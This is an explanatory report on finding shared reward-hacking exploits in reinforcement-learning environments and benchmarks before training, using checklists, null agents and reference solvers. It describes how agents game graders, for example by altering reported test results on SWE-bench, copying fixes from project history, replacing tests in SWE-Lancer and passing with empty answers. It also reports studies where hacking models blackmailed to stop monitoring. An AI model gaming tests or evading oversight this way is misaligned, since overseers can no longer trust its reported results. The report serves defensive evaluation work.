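# Detecting shared exploits in reinforcement-learning environments before training: null agents, impossible tasks and harness red-teaming

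## Training environments, harnesses and shared exploits

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a program gives the attempt a score, called the reward, and an optimiser adjusts the model's weights to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. AI developers use this method to train agents, which are language models that run commands, edit files or operate a web browser over many steps. Each attempt takes place in an environment, which consists of the task, the setting the agent acts in and the code that turns the outcome into a reward.

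Builders produce environments in large families that share set-up scripts and grading code. This saves labour, but one mistake in the shared code can let an agent earn reward on every task in the family without doing the work, which is a form of reward hacking. Industry practitioners interviewed by Epoch AI, a research institute, consistently named robustness against reward hacking as a key mark of quality, and said it was hard to make more tasks without lowering their quality. During 2025 and 2026, researchers published several methods for finding such flaws before training, and audits of how common the flaws are.

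### From prompt to reward

Harbor, a framework for running agents on tasks, defines a task as an instruction, an environment and a test script. Harbor uses "environment" mainly to mean the container, an isolated system with its own files and programs, but in reinforcement learning the word usually covers all three parts. Harbor's *Overview* lists the contents of a task folder: the instruction, a settings file, the recipe for building the container, a script that solves the task, and the tests. Meridian Labs' *Task Format* describes the solution script as an optional sanity check, which the builder runs and expects to pass the tests.

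The harness is the software around the task. It starts the container, shows the model the instruction, runs the model's commands, stops the attempt at some limit, calls the grader and records the score. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on grader errors, distinguishes three types of grader: programs that compare a final answer with a reference, programs that run the response (for example, against unit tests), and language models that act as judges.

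*Arctic-SWE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained small models on coding tasks built from bugs in software projects. For each task, the builder keeps the issue that describes the bug, a set of tests, and the "gold patch", the known correct fix. The issue might be that a calendar library rejects 29 February. The harness starts a container with the unfixed code and gives the model the issue, a shell tool and a text-editing tool. The model has up to 100 turns to look through the files, reproduce the error, edit the code and submit. The harness then runs the tests, some of which fail on the buggy code and pass with the gold patch. If they all pass on the model's version, the reward is 1.

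One attempt teaches the optimiser little, so the harness runs a group of them, eight in the later Arctic-SWE runs, and compares the rewards. Under GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a common training method, attempt *i* receives the advantage

A_i = (r_i − μ) / σ

where r_i is its reward and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. A positive advantage makes the attempt's steps more likely in future and a negative one makes them less likely. If one attempt in eight passes, its advantage is about +2.6 and each of the seven failures gets about −0.4. Nothing enters the formula except the rewards. If the lone success came from a trick, the update reinforces the trick.

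### One template, many tasks

Builders of large task sets usually reuse templates and scaffolding instead of writing every task from scratch. The simplest templates are sentences with blanks. The arithmetic generator used in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026), for example, fills in decimal numbers to add and subtract, and one grader checks every answer. Coding tasks differ far more in content, but their scaffolding repeats. A single Harbor command creates a new task folder with the standard files for the builder to fill in. Shared scaffolding can also prevent errors. Harbor's *Differences from Terminal-Bench* says the new format's structure stops builders from copying the tests into the container image, a common error in an older format.

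A shared exploit is a single strategy that earns reward on many or all tasks in a family without doing the work those tasks were meant to require. The strategy stays the same across tasks, but its output can differ. For example, an agent that copies each task's solution from the same unprotected location is using one exploit, even though it submits something different each time. A flaw in the harness may be exploitable on every task in the family, whereas a bug in one task's tests is exploitable only on that task.

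SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real software issues, is the clearest example. Its harness runs the tests inside the container that holds the agent's patch and reads the results from there. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) showed that a patch can change the reported results instead of fixing the faulty code, and that this one exploit passes almost every task in the benchmark. They classify this flaw as a failure to isolate the agent from the grader.

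Liu and colleagues examined another family-wide flaw, in the benchmark SWE-bench Pro. The container included the project's full history, so an agent could look up the later fix. With access to the history and the network, their agent cheated in 19 of 60 trials and resolved 65% of the tasks. After they removed the history and blocked the network, it resolved 50%, and they found no cheating.

A shared exploit is easy to confuse with a hackable task. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, calls an individual coding task hackable if its tests accept a patch that behaves differently from the gold patch. A family can contain many hackable tasks but no shared exploit if each task's tests miss a different mistake. The builder then has to repair the tasks one by one.

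Leaked data differs from a shared exploit because it lets a model pass by memorising the answer, even if the grader is flawless. Under the strictest criterion in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026), a test item has leaked if the model can reproduce the whole question, any accompanying material and the reference answer. A new task from the same template can be used to distinguish the two, because a shared exploit will work as well as before but a memorised answer won't help.

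A shared exploit exists whether or not a particular model tends to use it. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit. Getting models to hack these problems through reinforcement learning was harder than the researchers expected. In their fine-tuning experiments, the GPT-OSS models carried over a tendency to hack to other coding problems much more readily than the Qwen 3 models did. A builder who tests an environment on one well-behaved model and sees no hacking therefore learns more about the model than about the environment.

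### False passes and false fails

A grader can err in two directions. A false pass rewards a wrong outcome, and a false fail withholds reward from a right one. *Checking the Checkers* defines their rates as conditional probabilities. With r* for the reward a perfect grader would give and r̃ for the reward the actual grader gives,

false pass rate = P(r̃ = 1 | r* = 0)

false fail rate = P(r̃ = 0 | r* = 1)

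One rate is calculated over wrong outcomes and the other over right outcomes, so neither gives the share of all rewards that went to wrong work. The rates also depend on how r* is defined. If r* depends only on the outcome, an agent that copies the official fix from the project's history has submitted correct code, so its reward is not a false pass. Copying the fix is still plainly reward hacking, and a test that looks only for wrong outcomes will miss it.

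False fails are common in mathematics, where rigid answer matching marks many valid answers wrong, as *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) notes. In a one-off test, false fails and false passes do similar damage, the first lowering the score and the second raising it, but in training their effects are very different. A false fail teaches the model to avoid some correct way of answering, and it can usually find another. A false pass rewards a wrong answer, which encourages the model to repeat it. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) points out that repeated reward is enough to cause this, even if the model has no access to the grader's code.

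Egashira and colleagues compared false rejections with false passes by planting errors in the grader for their arithmetic tasks. When the grader rejected correct answers in a certain format, training was slower but ended at a similar level, and moderate random errors had much the same effect. False passes did more harm, as two experiments showed. In the first, the grader accepted any answer close enough to the true one, and by about step 50 it was passing nearly all of the model's wrong answers. Almost every attempt then earned the same reward, so the model had little to learn from and its accuracy stalled. In the second, a single keyword guaranteed reward. When the keyword was "Certainly", the model still did mostly sound arithmetic but levelled off below its potential. When it was "python", the model began writing imitation code with an arbitrary number as the result, and its accuracy fell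 to nearly zero.

### Is it worth checking before training?

Rajan argues that before anyone commits computing time, they should know what fraction of a training set rewards wrong solutions. Rajan also found wrong fixes among the attempts marked successful in two public training sets, and these can do harm in later training. Khalifa, Khan and Tafveez (2026) report in *Countdown-Code* that hacking examples making up 1% of a model's fine-tuning data were enough for the behaviour to resurface in later reinforcement learning.

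Waiting for visible signs of hacking during training is also risky. The reward curve doesn't give a reliable warning, because hacking raises it just as real progress does. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) tracked a measure of how far a model had internalised a flawed coding reward, and found that the measure began to rise about 40 steps before the hacking itself.

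A larger worry is that a model that learns to cheat on code may behave worse elsewhere. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, built an open environment to replicate a 2025 result of that kind by MacDiarmid and colleagues. They gave 103 coding problems incorrect test cases, so that honest solutions would fail. They left two exploits open, one that skips the tests and one that hard-codes the expected outputs, and hinted at both in the prompt. They then trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct for 24 steps in each of five runs. As a control, they trained it on a version with both exploits blocked.

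In the runs where the model learned to hack, it was hacking almost all the time by the end. As hacking increased, so did the model's misalignment scores on tests that included a chance to blackmail someone to stop a monitoring system and a chance to frame a colleague. Models that never learned to hack showed no such rise. Jose and Stastny also tried telling the model during training that hacking was acceptable in this case. The model still hacked, but its misalignment scores stayed close to those of models that had never learned to. So the rise in misalignment seems to depend on how the model interprets hacking as well as on the undeserved reward.

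The best evidence on the other side is Zhang's *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026). Zhang fixed the main hypotheses and thresholds before collecting the data, then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the same 250 short programming tasks under two reward conditions, with five random seeds for each. One condition used the original tests, about three per task, and the other used a separate set of about a hundred per task. After 400 steps, Zhang scored the models from both conditions on 292 unseen tasks, using the larger kind of test set. The models trained with the larger test sets scored 0.20 percentage points higher (90% interval −0.42 to +0.74), well inside the 1.5-point limit Zhang had set for a harmless difference.

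The weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points. Zhang audited every false pass, classed 47.57% as real bugs, and attributed most of the rest to faults in the larger test set or its inputs. But the share of false passes did not grow during training, and the untrained model already made the same kinds of mistake. Runs of 800 steps on two other small models also showed no growth, although for one of them the evidence was too weak to rule it out.

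These results are compatible. Zhang measured programming ability and did not test for misaligned conduct, which Jose and Stastny did measure. The models also differ in size by a factor of nearly fifty. The most important difference here is the kind of flaw. Zhang's false passes were honest-looking mistakes, each specific to its own task, so there was no single habit for the optimiser to strengthen across the whole set. In Jose and Stastny's environment, a trick that earned reward on one problem also earned it on the others, and honest work earned none. These conditions, with hints supplied, were close to ideal for learning a shared exploit. The experiment shows what can happen once a model learns one, but how often an accidental flaw would lead to the same outcome is still unknown.

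Liu and colleagues found a larger difference in programming ability than 0.20 points in a similar comparison. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 4,889 repository tasks that were identical in both arms except for the tests. At step 200, the model trained with strengthened tests solved 59.1% of a held-out benchmark, while the other model had reached no more than 55.5% by step 350. Yet the other model looked better during training, having "mastered" 40.9% of its tasks by step 250, compared with 29.0% for the model with strengthened tests. Most of the paper's comparisons use a single seed, so the size of the gain is uncertain. The most likely reading of both experiments is that weak tests do little harm on short tasks with small models and more on long tasks, but nobody has varied task length and model size separately.

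### Benchmarks as stand-ins

Most published audits examine benchmarks, which anyone can download, rather than the environments that companies train on. The two are built in nearly the same way. Thinking Machines, an AI company, documents an interface that loads the same Harbor tasks for both evaluation and training. The agent gets a command line in a container, and the test results decide the reward. If a harness lets an agent tamper with its results during evaluation, it will also let an agent do so during training.

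It is harder to infer whether an agent would learn to do so. A benchmark run gives a model with fixed weights a few tries at each task, and an exploit that appears once in several hundred attempts barely changes the score. In training, that one success can earn a large positive advantage, and the update then makes the model slightly more likely to repeat it. Egashira and colleagues saw complete collapse from errors that were very rare at first, so a low hack rate on a benchmark is weak evidence that a model won't learn to hack in training. Audits can also overstate the danger. Rajan's attacking model saw the first lines of the gold patch, which a model in training would not see, and it found fewer exploits without them.

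Some studies have tested training tasks directly. Rajan ran the same attacker on a benchmark and a public training set, and found 11 of 49 tasks hackable in the benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, and between 2 and 4 of 16 in the training set, R2E-Gym. The samples are too small to determine which is more hackable. Liu and colleagues checked 17,861 training tasks that had already passed the standard validation, and found that a plausible but wrong patch earned full reward on 5,351 of them (30%).

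## Checklists for task validity and outcome validity

The simplest way to look for shared flaws is to read an environment's code against a checklist. Zhu, Jin and colleagues provide one, the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (NeurIPS, 2025). They wrote it for benchmarks and tried it only on benchmarks, but most of its questions concern containers, graders and reference solutions, which training environments also have.

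### Two kinds of validity

A benchmark score is supposed to reflect what an agent can do. Zhu and colleagues split that inference into two steps. Task validity means that an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the capability the task targets. Outcome validity means that the agent receives a positive result if and only if it did the task. When both hold,

agent has the capability ⇔ agent does the task ⇔ grader reports success

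Each "if and only if" can fail in two directions. Without task validity, an agent may find a shortcut that makes the capability unnecessary, or the task may be impossible even for an agent that has the capability. Without outcome validity, the grader passes some wrong solutions or fails some correct ones.

A shared exploit can break task validity or outcome validity. The SWE-bench patch that changes the reported test results breaks outcome validity because the bug is still there. Looking up the official fix in the project's history, as an agent did on SWE-bench Pro, breaks task validity because it takes no programming skill.

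The boundary between task validity and outcome validity is not always clear. A do-nothing agent passes many tasks in τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark. Zhu and colleagues use this as their main example of failed task validity, but their detailed scores record the flaw under outcome validity and give τ-bench full marks for task validity. For a builder, whether the checklist reveals a flaw matters more than which heading the flaw belongs under.

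### Where the questions came from

Zhu and colleagues began with 78 benchmarks. Eight large AI developers had used most of these in model releases between January 2024 and March 2025. From the 78, they chose 17 widely used benchmarks that require multi-step reasoning or running commands. They drew their checklist items from good practice in those 17, published bug reports, advice from the software-testing literature and their own experience of building benchmarks. For example, the item on flaky tests, which pass or fail unpredictably, comes from a survey of software testing. The item on cleaning up between tasks draws on good practice in SWE-bench and a reported flaw in KernelBench, a benchmark for programs that run on graphics processors.

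The checklist has ten items on task validity, twenty on outcome validity and thirteen on how benchmark developers report their results. The outcome items are sorted by type of grader, so only a few apply to any one benchmark. Because so many items come from known bugs, the checklist works well for finding repeats of old mistakes. It will reveal a new kind of exploit only if one of the more general questions covers it. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the list may not be exhaustive.

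### Questions that cover a whole family

Some checklist items must be checked for each task, such as whether the reference answer is correct. Others concern the code around the tasks, so one answer can apply to the whole task family.

One of these checks is whether the harness clears all leftover data before a new task starts. BIRD, a benchmark of database queries, failed it because the harness didn't open the database file in read-only mode or restore it between runs, so an agent's stray edit could affect later tasks. The risk is greater in training, where the harness runs the same tasks many times and something left behind by one attempt could help all later attempts.

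A related item requires the agent to be fully isolated from the reference answers. KernelBench failed it because the grader ran the reference program before the agent's program in the same process, so the agent's program could have read the correct results from memory.

The checklist also recommends an automatic reference solver, a program that completes the tasks correctly and so should pass them. If the solver fails across a family of tasks, the most likely cause is a fault in their shared code. If it passes, the tasks are solvable and the grader accepts at least one right answer to each. A pass doesn't show that the grader rejects wrong answers, since a grader that accepts everything would also accept the reference solutions.

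Unusual results in pilot runs can also point to flawed tasks. Easy tasks that agents keep failing may be impossible, and agents that succeed only on hard tasks may have found a shortcut. This check takes little effort, but it misses any shortcut the pilot agents don't use.

For graders that search a reply for the right answer, the checklist covers whether an agent could pass by guessing or listing every possible answer. WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on simulated websites, has this weakness because its text matching ignores irrelevant text in the reply. This weakness and an unreliable judging model together inflated scores by 1.4% to 5.2%.

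Other graders inspect the state of the environment after the agent has finished, for example whether a booking has changed. The expected state should be complex enough that a random or trivial change won't produce it. The grader should also check the parts of the state that should have stayed the same. OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer tasks, checks only the parts relevant to each task, so an agent could do damage elsewhere and still pass.

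### What the assessment of ten benchmarks found

Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten open-source benchmarks and gave one point for each item satisfied. Seven benchmarks had flaws in task validity, seven had flaws in outcome validity, and all ten had shortcomings in reporting. Nine, for instance, gave no results for a trivial agent. When Zhu and colleagues found a new problem using the checklist, they ran experiments to measure its effect.

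The most serious case was SWE-Lancer, which consists of freelance software jobs. Its tests were in a password-protected archive that the agent could reach. The password stopped the agent from reading the tests but not from replacing them, so an agent could substitute tests that always pass and score 100% without completing any jobs. This is a shared exploit because the same substitution works on every task.

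KernelBench has a subtler flaw in its grader, which compares each generated program's output with that of a trusted implementation on random inputs. The inputs vary in their values but always have the same shape and memory layout, so programs that would fail on other inputs can pass. To measure the effect, Zhu and colleagues sampled three programs for each level-1 task and asked a language model, o3-mini, to look for flaws and write tests that would expose them. They checked the tests by hand, then ran them on a large set of programs from an earlier project. The original grader had overestimated the share of correct programs by 31 percentage points.

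All the tasks share this grader, but many of the false passes may be unintentional errors that differ between programs. Some KernelBench tasks are more worrying because the correct output barely depends on the input. The correct output for one is max(0, *x* − 2), which is zero for every *x* between 0 and 1. If the random inputs all fall in that range, a program that always returns zero will pass.

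In OSWorld, the error lowered scores instead of raising them. The grader identified parts of live web pages by their position or label, and 13 of the 46 tasks that use the Chrome browser broke when the websites changed. Zhu and colleagues estimate that this lowered the score of UI-TARS, then the best open-source agent on the benchmark, by 28 percentage points on the Chrome tasks. But 13 is 28% of 46, so the estimate can be right only if the agent would have passed all 13 broken tasks, and it is best treated as an upper limit.

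### Two grading faults in CVE-Bench

Zhu and colleagues also used the checklist to repair CVE-Bench, a benchmark they had helped to build. It tests whether agents can exploit real security flaws in web applications. The agent passes if it achieves any of several attack goals, such as making the application unavailable. A weak check on one goal can therefore let the agent easily pass every task that offers that goal.

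The first fault concerned an attack that extracts information from a database through delays. The attacker sends a query that tells the database to pause if a guess about its contents is true, then times the reply. The grader counted the attack as successful if the pause command appeared in the database's log, but a command can appear there even if the database never executed it. An agent could therefore pass by including the command anywhere in a query, without learning anything about the contents. This inflated scores by 32.5%.

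Zhu and colleagues list this as a breach of the item on whether the grader recognises every valid final state. The item on trivial changes fits better, because the grader accepted too much rather than too little. The mismatch is minor, but it suggests that reviewers can find a flaw through a checklist question that doesn't quite describe it.

The second fault involved an attack in which the agent tricks the application into contacting a forbidden server. The grader checked only whether something had contacted the server. Zhu and colleagues suspected a bug when agents consistently passed this goal in mock attempts run for the checklist item on reference solvers. The agents were on the same network as the server and could contact it directly, without attacking the application. Once the server refused direct requests, success rates fell by 10%.

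The two effects should not be added, because Zhu and colleagues put the overall reduction in overestimated performance at 33 percentage points. They also had cybersecurity experts confirm the improvement. Of all the cases, this is the best evidence that a checklist is useful during construction, although the people who built the benchmark were better placed than most reviewers to understand its grader.

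### Asking what the agent controls

Wang, Li and colleagues, the Berkeley group that found the SWE-bench exploit, wrote the Agent-Eval Checklist from a computer security perspective. They derived its 30 yes/no items from eight classes of flaw behind past incidents of reward hacking. The items fall into seven groups: isolation, input handling, judge models, scoring, evaluation logic, permissions and adversarial testing. Zhu and colleagues mainly ask whether a score is a sound measurement, whereas reviewers using the Berkeley list take each input that the scorer reads and ask what would happen if the agent controlled it.

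As a result, the list includes items that the older one lacks. Under one item, the grader must not run text from the agent as code, because doing so could let the agent change the grader. Another requires builders to count crashed tasks in the total when they calculate a score. Otherwise an agent could raise its average by crashing the tasks it would have failed. A third is to check that the grader actually calls its validation functions, since a check that never runs gives no protection.

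The older list has items of its own that matter even when nobody is cheating. They cover whether the versions of required tools are specified, whether the environment stays frozen after release, whether there is an automatic reference solver, and whether developers have measured the quality of their tests, for example by how much of the code the tests exercise. None of the 30 Berkeley items would have caught the broken web pages in OSWorld, because the agent did not cause the websites to change.

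SWE-bench Verified passed the isolation item in the 2025 assessment because the agent could not reach the reference answers or the host computer's files. The first item on the Berkeley list is stricter and requires the evaluation code to run outside the agent's container. SWE-bench Verified fails that item, and the exploit depends on this weakness. A builder should therefore use both lists, but the Berkeley list is the better place to start for shared exploits.

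### How much a tick is worth

A ticked item means that a reviewer looked for a problem and didn't find one. The 2025 assessment of SWE-bench Verified ticked the item on implementation flaws, with the comment that "the evaluation process is secure", but the Berkeley exploit later showed that it wasn't secure.

Some of the published scores also conflict with the paper's main text. The main text uses KernelBench as an example of poor clean-up between tasks, but the appendix marks it as passing that item. The main text also criticizes WebArena for relying on a judge model whose accuracy was untested, but the appendix gives it the point because its developers had tested the judge. These inconsistencies do little harm to the main findings, which rest on experiments, but they would matter more to a builder who had only the scores.

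Yes/no items also don't show how serious a flaw is. The seven benchmarks with flawed task validity include MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions whose only fault under that heading is that the prompt doesn't state the versions of important tools. They also include SWE-Lancer, where an agent could get full marks for no work. Wang, Li and colleagues point out that flaws can also be harmless separately but serious together. For example, internet access may not help an agent cheat until someone puts the answers online. A reviewer who considers one item at a time can miss such combinations.

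Wang, Li and colleagues note that the work of applying a checklist grows in proportion to the number of benchmarks, and that each revision requires going through the questions again. Environment families reduce this work, because one careful reading of the harness covers every task that uses it, but they also make it riskier to skip a review.

### Handing the checklist to a model

One way to reduce the human effort of checking tasks is to have a language model do it. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with two agents. The first collects a task's instructions, environment files, tests and reference answer and arranges them in a standard format. The second inspects them for faults in the instructions, environment or grading. It gives each fault a severity score, cites the files that support its finding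 and suggests a repair. A score of 2 means a major fault that makes the task unsolvable, and a score of 1 means a minor fault that an expert could work around.

The system checked 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. It flagged major faults in 25.7% of them and only minor faults in a further 15.1%. The rate of major faults was lowest in mathematics (13.2%) and coding (14.1%) and highest in safety and alignment (42.2%).

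The model could be wrong, so Wang, Bianchi and colleagues checked its findings in several ways. The most convincing check compared them with fixes proposed independently by the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of command-line tasks. The tasks they proposed to fix contained 21 separate issues, excluding some routine ones. The system found 14 of the 21 under strict matching and 17 when partial matches were counted. It also flagged both tasks that OpenAI had singled out as unreliable when it stopped using SWE-bench Verified. On a scientific benchmark, it found 10 of the 12 known issues that other researchers had listed.

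The researchers checked for false alarms by manually reviewing 56 of the system's major findings from 12 prominent benchmarks. They judged 73% fully correct and 91% at least partly correct. If the 73% figure held across all 168 benchmarks, the share of tasks with major faults would be closer to 19% than to 26%. This correction is rough because the review counted findings rather than tasks and the sample did not represent all the benchmarks. Any faults the system missed would raise the figure again.

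The main audit probably missed some faults because it only read the files. On eight benchmarks, the researchers also gave the system records of agents attempting the tasks. With the files alone, the system caught, on average, about half of the major faults that it found with the records. Some faults, such as a change in the environment during a run, are visible only when the task is running. A human reviewer with a checklist and no pilot runs has the same limitation.

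Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* that a similar audit of 50 complex tasks with five models cost less than $15. But they say that experts need to review the findings, and that neither the severity labels nor the confidence scores are calibrated. A builder can therefore afford to run an audit after every revision, but should treat the findings as leads for experts to check.

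The share of tasks that an audit flags is a poor guide to shared exploits. The severity scale gives its highest score to faults that make a task unsolvable, which mostly block correct work instead of letting incorrect work pass. When Wang, Bianchi and colleagues removed the flagged tasks from SWE-bench Verified, average performance rose by 9.9%, which suggests that many of the faults had been blocking correct work. The exploit found by Wang, Li and colleagues works on almost every task in SWE-bench Verified, so it must work on most of the tasks that the audit did not flag.

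## Null agents: scoring empty and trivial submissions

A reviewer who reads a grader's code may misjudge what it will do, so it also helps to run the grader on work that deserves no credit. The simplest source of such work is a null agent, which does nothing or gives an empty or fixed answer whatever the task says. It should score zero on any task that takes effort. The test needs no language model and usually involves little more than starting each container once.

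Builders rarely publish a trivial agent's score. Of the benchmarks that Zhu and colleagues assessed, only GAIA, a set of questions for general-purpose assistants, had a published one, and the trivial agent was a search engine.

### Kinds of null agent

Null agents differ in what they submit, and each kind can expose a different fault.

| Null agent | What it submits | What a pass suggests |
|---|---|---|
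| No action | Nothing, because it exits at once | The starting state already satisfies the grader |
| Empty answer | A blank reply, or an empty file in the expected format | The grader checks that an answer exists but ignores its content |
| Fixed answer | The same text or value on every task | Many tasks share an answer, or the grader ignores the question |
| Random action | Random choices among the allowed actions or answers | The answer is easy to guess, or a trivial change is enough |
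| Every answer | All the possibilities, or all the data it can reach | The grader looks for the right answer and ignores wrong ones beside it |

A builder should run the no-action and empty-answer agents separately, because a harness may give zero to an agent that never submits, without calling the grader, yet pass one that submits a blank answer. Fixed answers work best when they suit the task family, such as "0" for arithmetic or a stock refusal for customer service.

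The random agent needs several runs per task, and its expected score is the chance rate instead of zero, such as 25% on questions with four options. The agent that submits every answer fits the definition only loosely, because it may have to act to collect the data and its output differs between tasks. It is included here because its strategy never changes and requires no understanding of the task.

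### Running the reference solution alongside

A broken grader that rejects everything also gives a null agent zero. The builder therefore runs the reference solution on the same tasks and expects full marks. If the null agent fails and the reference passes, the grader at least distinguishes the two submissions. If both pass, either the grader accepts too much or the task takes no work. If both fail, the problem is probably in the container, the tests or the reference itself. It is rarer for the null agent to pass while the reference fails, and the first thing to check in that case is whether the success condition is reversed.

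SWE-bench-style tasks go through this pair of runs when they are built. The builder runs the tests on the unfixed code, which is what a no-action agent would submit, and then again with the gold patch, which is the reference solution. The builder keeps the task only if at least one test changes from failing to passing, so the tests for every remaining task have rejected an empty submission and accepted a correct one.

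This rule shows that the tests respond to something in the gold patch, but that may not be the fix for the bug in the issue. Rajan checked 384 rewarded attempts from Open-SWE-Traces, a public training set, and found two tasks whose tests covered only unrelated work that the project's developers had bundled into the same change. A patch that ignored the issue could earn full reward. If those tests fail on the original code, a null agent also fails, so the pair of runs doesn't reveal the problem.

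The two runs should also go through the same harness that training will use. A validation script may call the tests directly and skip the code that turns their output into a reward. Harbor's documentation explains that in the original Terminal-Bench, this code was a parser kept outside the task folders. If such a parser treated blank output as success, every task that used it would have the same fault, and a null agent could reveal it on the first task.

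Harbor, which now runs Terminal-Bench, automates the reference half of the pair. Its Oracle agent copies the task's solution folder into the container and runs the solution script, and the harness supplies the tests. New users run the Oracle agent on all of Terminal-Bench 2.0 to check their installation. For the other half, the builder needs an agent that exits without running a command. Quesma's *Migrating CompileBench to Harbor* notes that Harbor accepts custom agents, so the builder can write one. Harbor treats each trial as a rollout that produces a reward, so the null agent's score is the reward a model would receive for doing nothing.

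The reference solution is optional, but without one a builder can't tell a strict grader from a broken one. Quesma, a software company, also notes that the grading script can use any language or testing tool as long as it saves a score to a specified file. A null run quickly shows what the script saves when there is nothing to test.

### What follows from a pass

The argument from a null pass to a faulty grader has three premises:

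1. The task cannot be done without some action or information.
2. The agent supplied neither.
3. The grader gave credit.

If all three hold, the grader gives credit for work that nobody did. The third premise is the easiest to check, because the builder can see in the log whether the grader ran and what it returned. If the harness crashes and then fills in a default score, the fault is in the harness rather than the grader.

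The second premise can fail if the container isn't clean, because the null agent may then be rewarded for an earlier attempt's work. You can test for this by running the null agent twice, once in a new container and once straight after the reference solution, with the harness's normal clean-up in between. If the null agent passes only the second time, the clean-up is at fault.

The first premise, that the task requires action, is the hardest to establish because it depends on what the task is for. It is false for a large share of the tasks in τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark.

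### Doing nothing on τ-bench

In τ-bench, an agent talks to a simulated customer and can look up or change records in a database. The grader then compares the database with the expected final state. On some tasks it also checks that the agent's replies contain certain text.

In one task, a customer wants to cancel a flight and get a refund. The agent is supposed to look up the ticket and refuse if it is non-refundable. A refusal should leave the database unchanged, and this task has no required text, so an agent that exits immediately passes.

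Zhu and colleagues found that a do-nothing agent passed 38% of the airline tasks, more than the 35% they reported for an agent based on GPT-4o. It also passed 6% of the retail tasks. The original release had 50 airline and 115 retail tasks, according to systems-analysis.ru's *τ-bench*, so the do-nothing agent's shares come to 19 airline tasks and about 7 retail tasks.

Real agents compare even worse with the do-nothing agent when they have to succeed repeatedly. τ-bench measures reliability with pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds in all of *k* attempts at a task. The do-nothing agent passes the same tasks every time, so it scores 38% for any *k*. On the airline leaderboard in the τ-bench repository, an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 46% for one attempt but 22.5% for four.

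### Is the pass false?

The do-nothing agent's pass is correct if success only means that the database ends in the right state. *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken*, a blog post about the checklist, objects that the agent passes without understanding the airline's ticketing policy. A more practical objection is that the customer asked for something and got no reply, so the pass is false under any definition of success that includes serving the customer.

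The tasks that call for no change are still useful. They make up 38% of the total, so if Claude 3.5 Sonnet had reliably passed them, its score for four attempts could not have been as low as 22.5%. It must sometimes have failed them by making changes that the policy forbids. Deleting these tasks would remove a test of whether an agent can refrain from such changes, so it is better to change how they are graded.

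For training, it is safest to treat the pass as false, because the grader gives the same reward for giving up as for a careful refusal. Giving up is also the more reliable way to earn reward on these tasks, since an agent that investigates the request might change something by mistake. Giving up earns nothing on the other 62% of airline tasks, which limits the damage, but a model could still learn to stop whenever a request looks doubtful.

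### Telling a refusal from silence

One remedy is to require the reply to contain the reason for the refusal, such as the ticket's fare type. An empty reply then fails, but an agent that recites everything in the database may pass. Zhu and colleagues tested such an agent on τ-bench, and it passed 40% of airline tasks and 9.6% of retail tasks. It passed a few more tasks than an agent that does nothing, because the answer keys for those tasks are text copied from the database, and the grader only checks that this text appears somewhere in the reply. A grader that requires a reason therefore also needs to check that the reply doesn't include wrong ones.

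The grader could instead check the record of the agent's actions and require that the agent read the booking before refusing. This blocks an agent that exits at once, but an agent could learn to open the booking and then stop. The requirement could also fail an agent that found the same facts in another way.

An environment could also require agents to refuse through a dedicated command with a fixed list of reasons. An agent that submitted nothing would then fail, but if most tasks that call for refusal had the same correct reason, an agent that always refused for that reason would pass most of them. The builder should therefore add that agent to the set of null agents.

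Paired tasks are harder to exploit. The builder writes a second version of each request in which the ticket is refundable and the agent should issue the refund. An agent that always refuses, or never replies, will pass one version and fail the other. A benchmark can require an agent to pass both versions to get any credit. In training, each attempt usually needs a separate reward, so silence would still earn reward on the refusal version. But it would fail as often as it passed, and the model would have to read the ticket to do better.

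Several groups have since repaired τ-bench. *SABER* (2025) released τ-Bench Verified, which corrects annotation errors and clarifies policies in both domains. A Princeton leaderboard offers a version with only 26 of the 50 airline tasks, dropping the others for faults such as wrong answer keys, ambiguous instructions and dates already in the past. The maintainers' successor, τ²-bench, includes code fixes, and the 2026 version, τ³-bench, includes more than 75 task fixes, according to Future AGI, which sells evaluation tools.

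Correcting the answer keys doesn't stop a do-nothing agent from passing tasks that call for a refusal, because the correct key for those tasks is still an unchanged database. Anyone who trains on one of the newer versions should run the do-nothing agent on it first.

### Empty answers on WebArena and FieldWorkArena

WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on simulated websites, has a similar weakness. Some of its tasks are impossible, and the agent is expected to answer "N/A". Zhu and colleagues found that the language model grading these tasks accepted an empty reply as correct, even though it had the expected answer to compare with, so an agent could pass them without visiting a single page.

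The clearest case is FieldWorkArena, a benchmark in which agents look for safety hazards and breaches of procedure in factories and shops. An agent that submitted an empty data structure passed all 890 tasks. *Every Major Agent Benchmark Just Got Hacked. Here's What Still Holds Up*, a newsletter article on the Berkeley audit, attributes this to a validator that never compares the submission with the correct answer. Nobody can report a hazard without looking for it, so all three premises hold here and none of the passes was deserved.

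The pattern of passes can help a builder locate a fault. When a null agent passes every task, as on FieldWorkArena, the cause is almost certainly in code that all the tasks share. When it passes only one recognisable group, such as refusals or "N/A" questions, the builder should look at how the grader handles that group. Passes with nothing obvious in common are more likely to come from mistakes in individual tasks.

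### The constant response of 2024

The idea of scoring a fixed answer became well known in October 2024, when Zheng, Pang and colleagues published *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*. They tested a "null model", which returned the same text for every instruction, on three benchmarks that use a language model as the judge. One of these, AlpacaEval 2.0, has 805 instructions. For each instruction, the judge compares the model's response with one from a reference model and picks the better. The main score is a win rate adjusted for response length, because judges tend to favour long responses.

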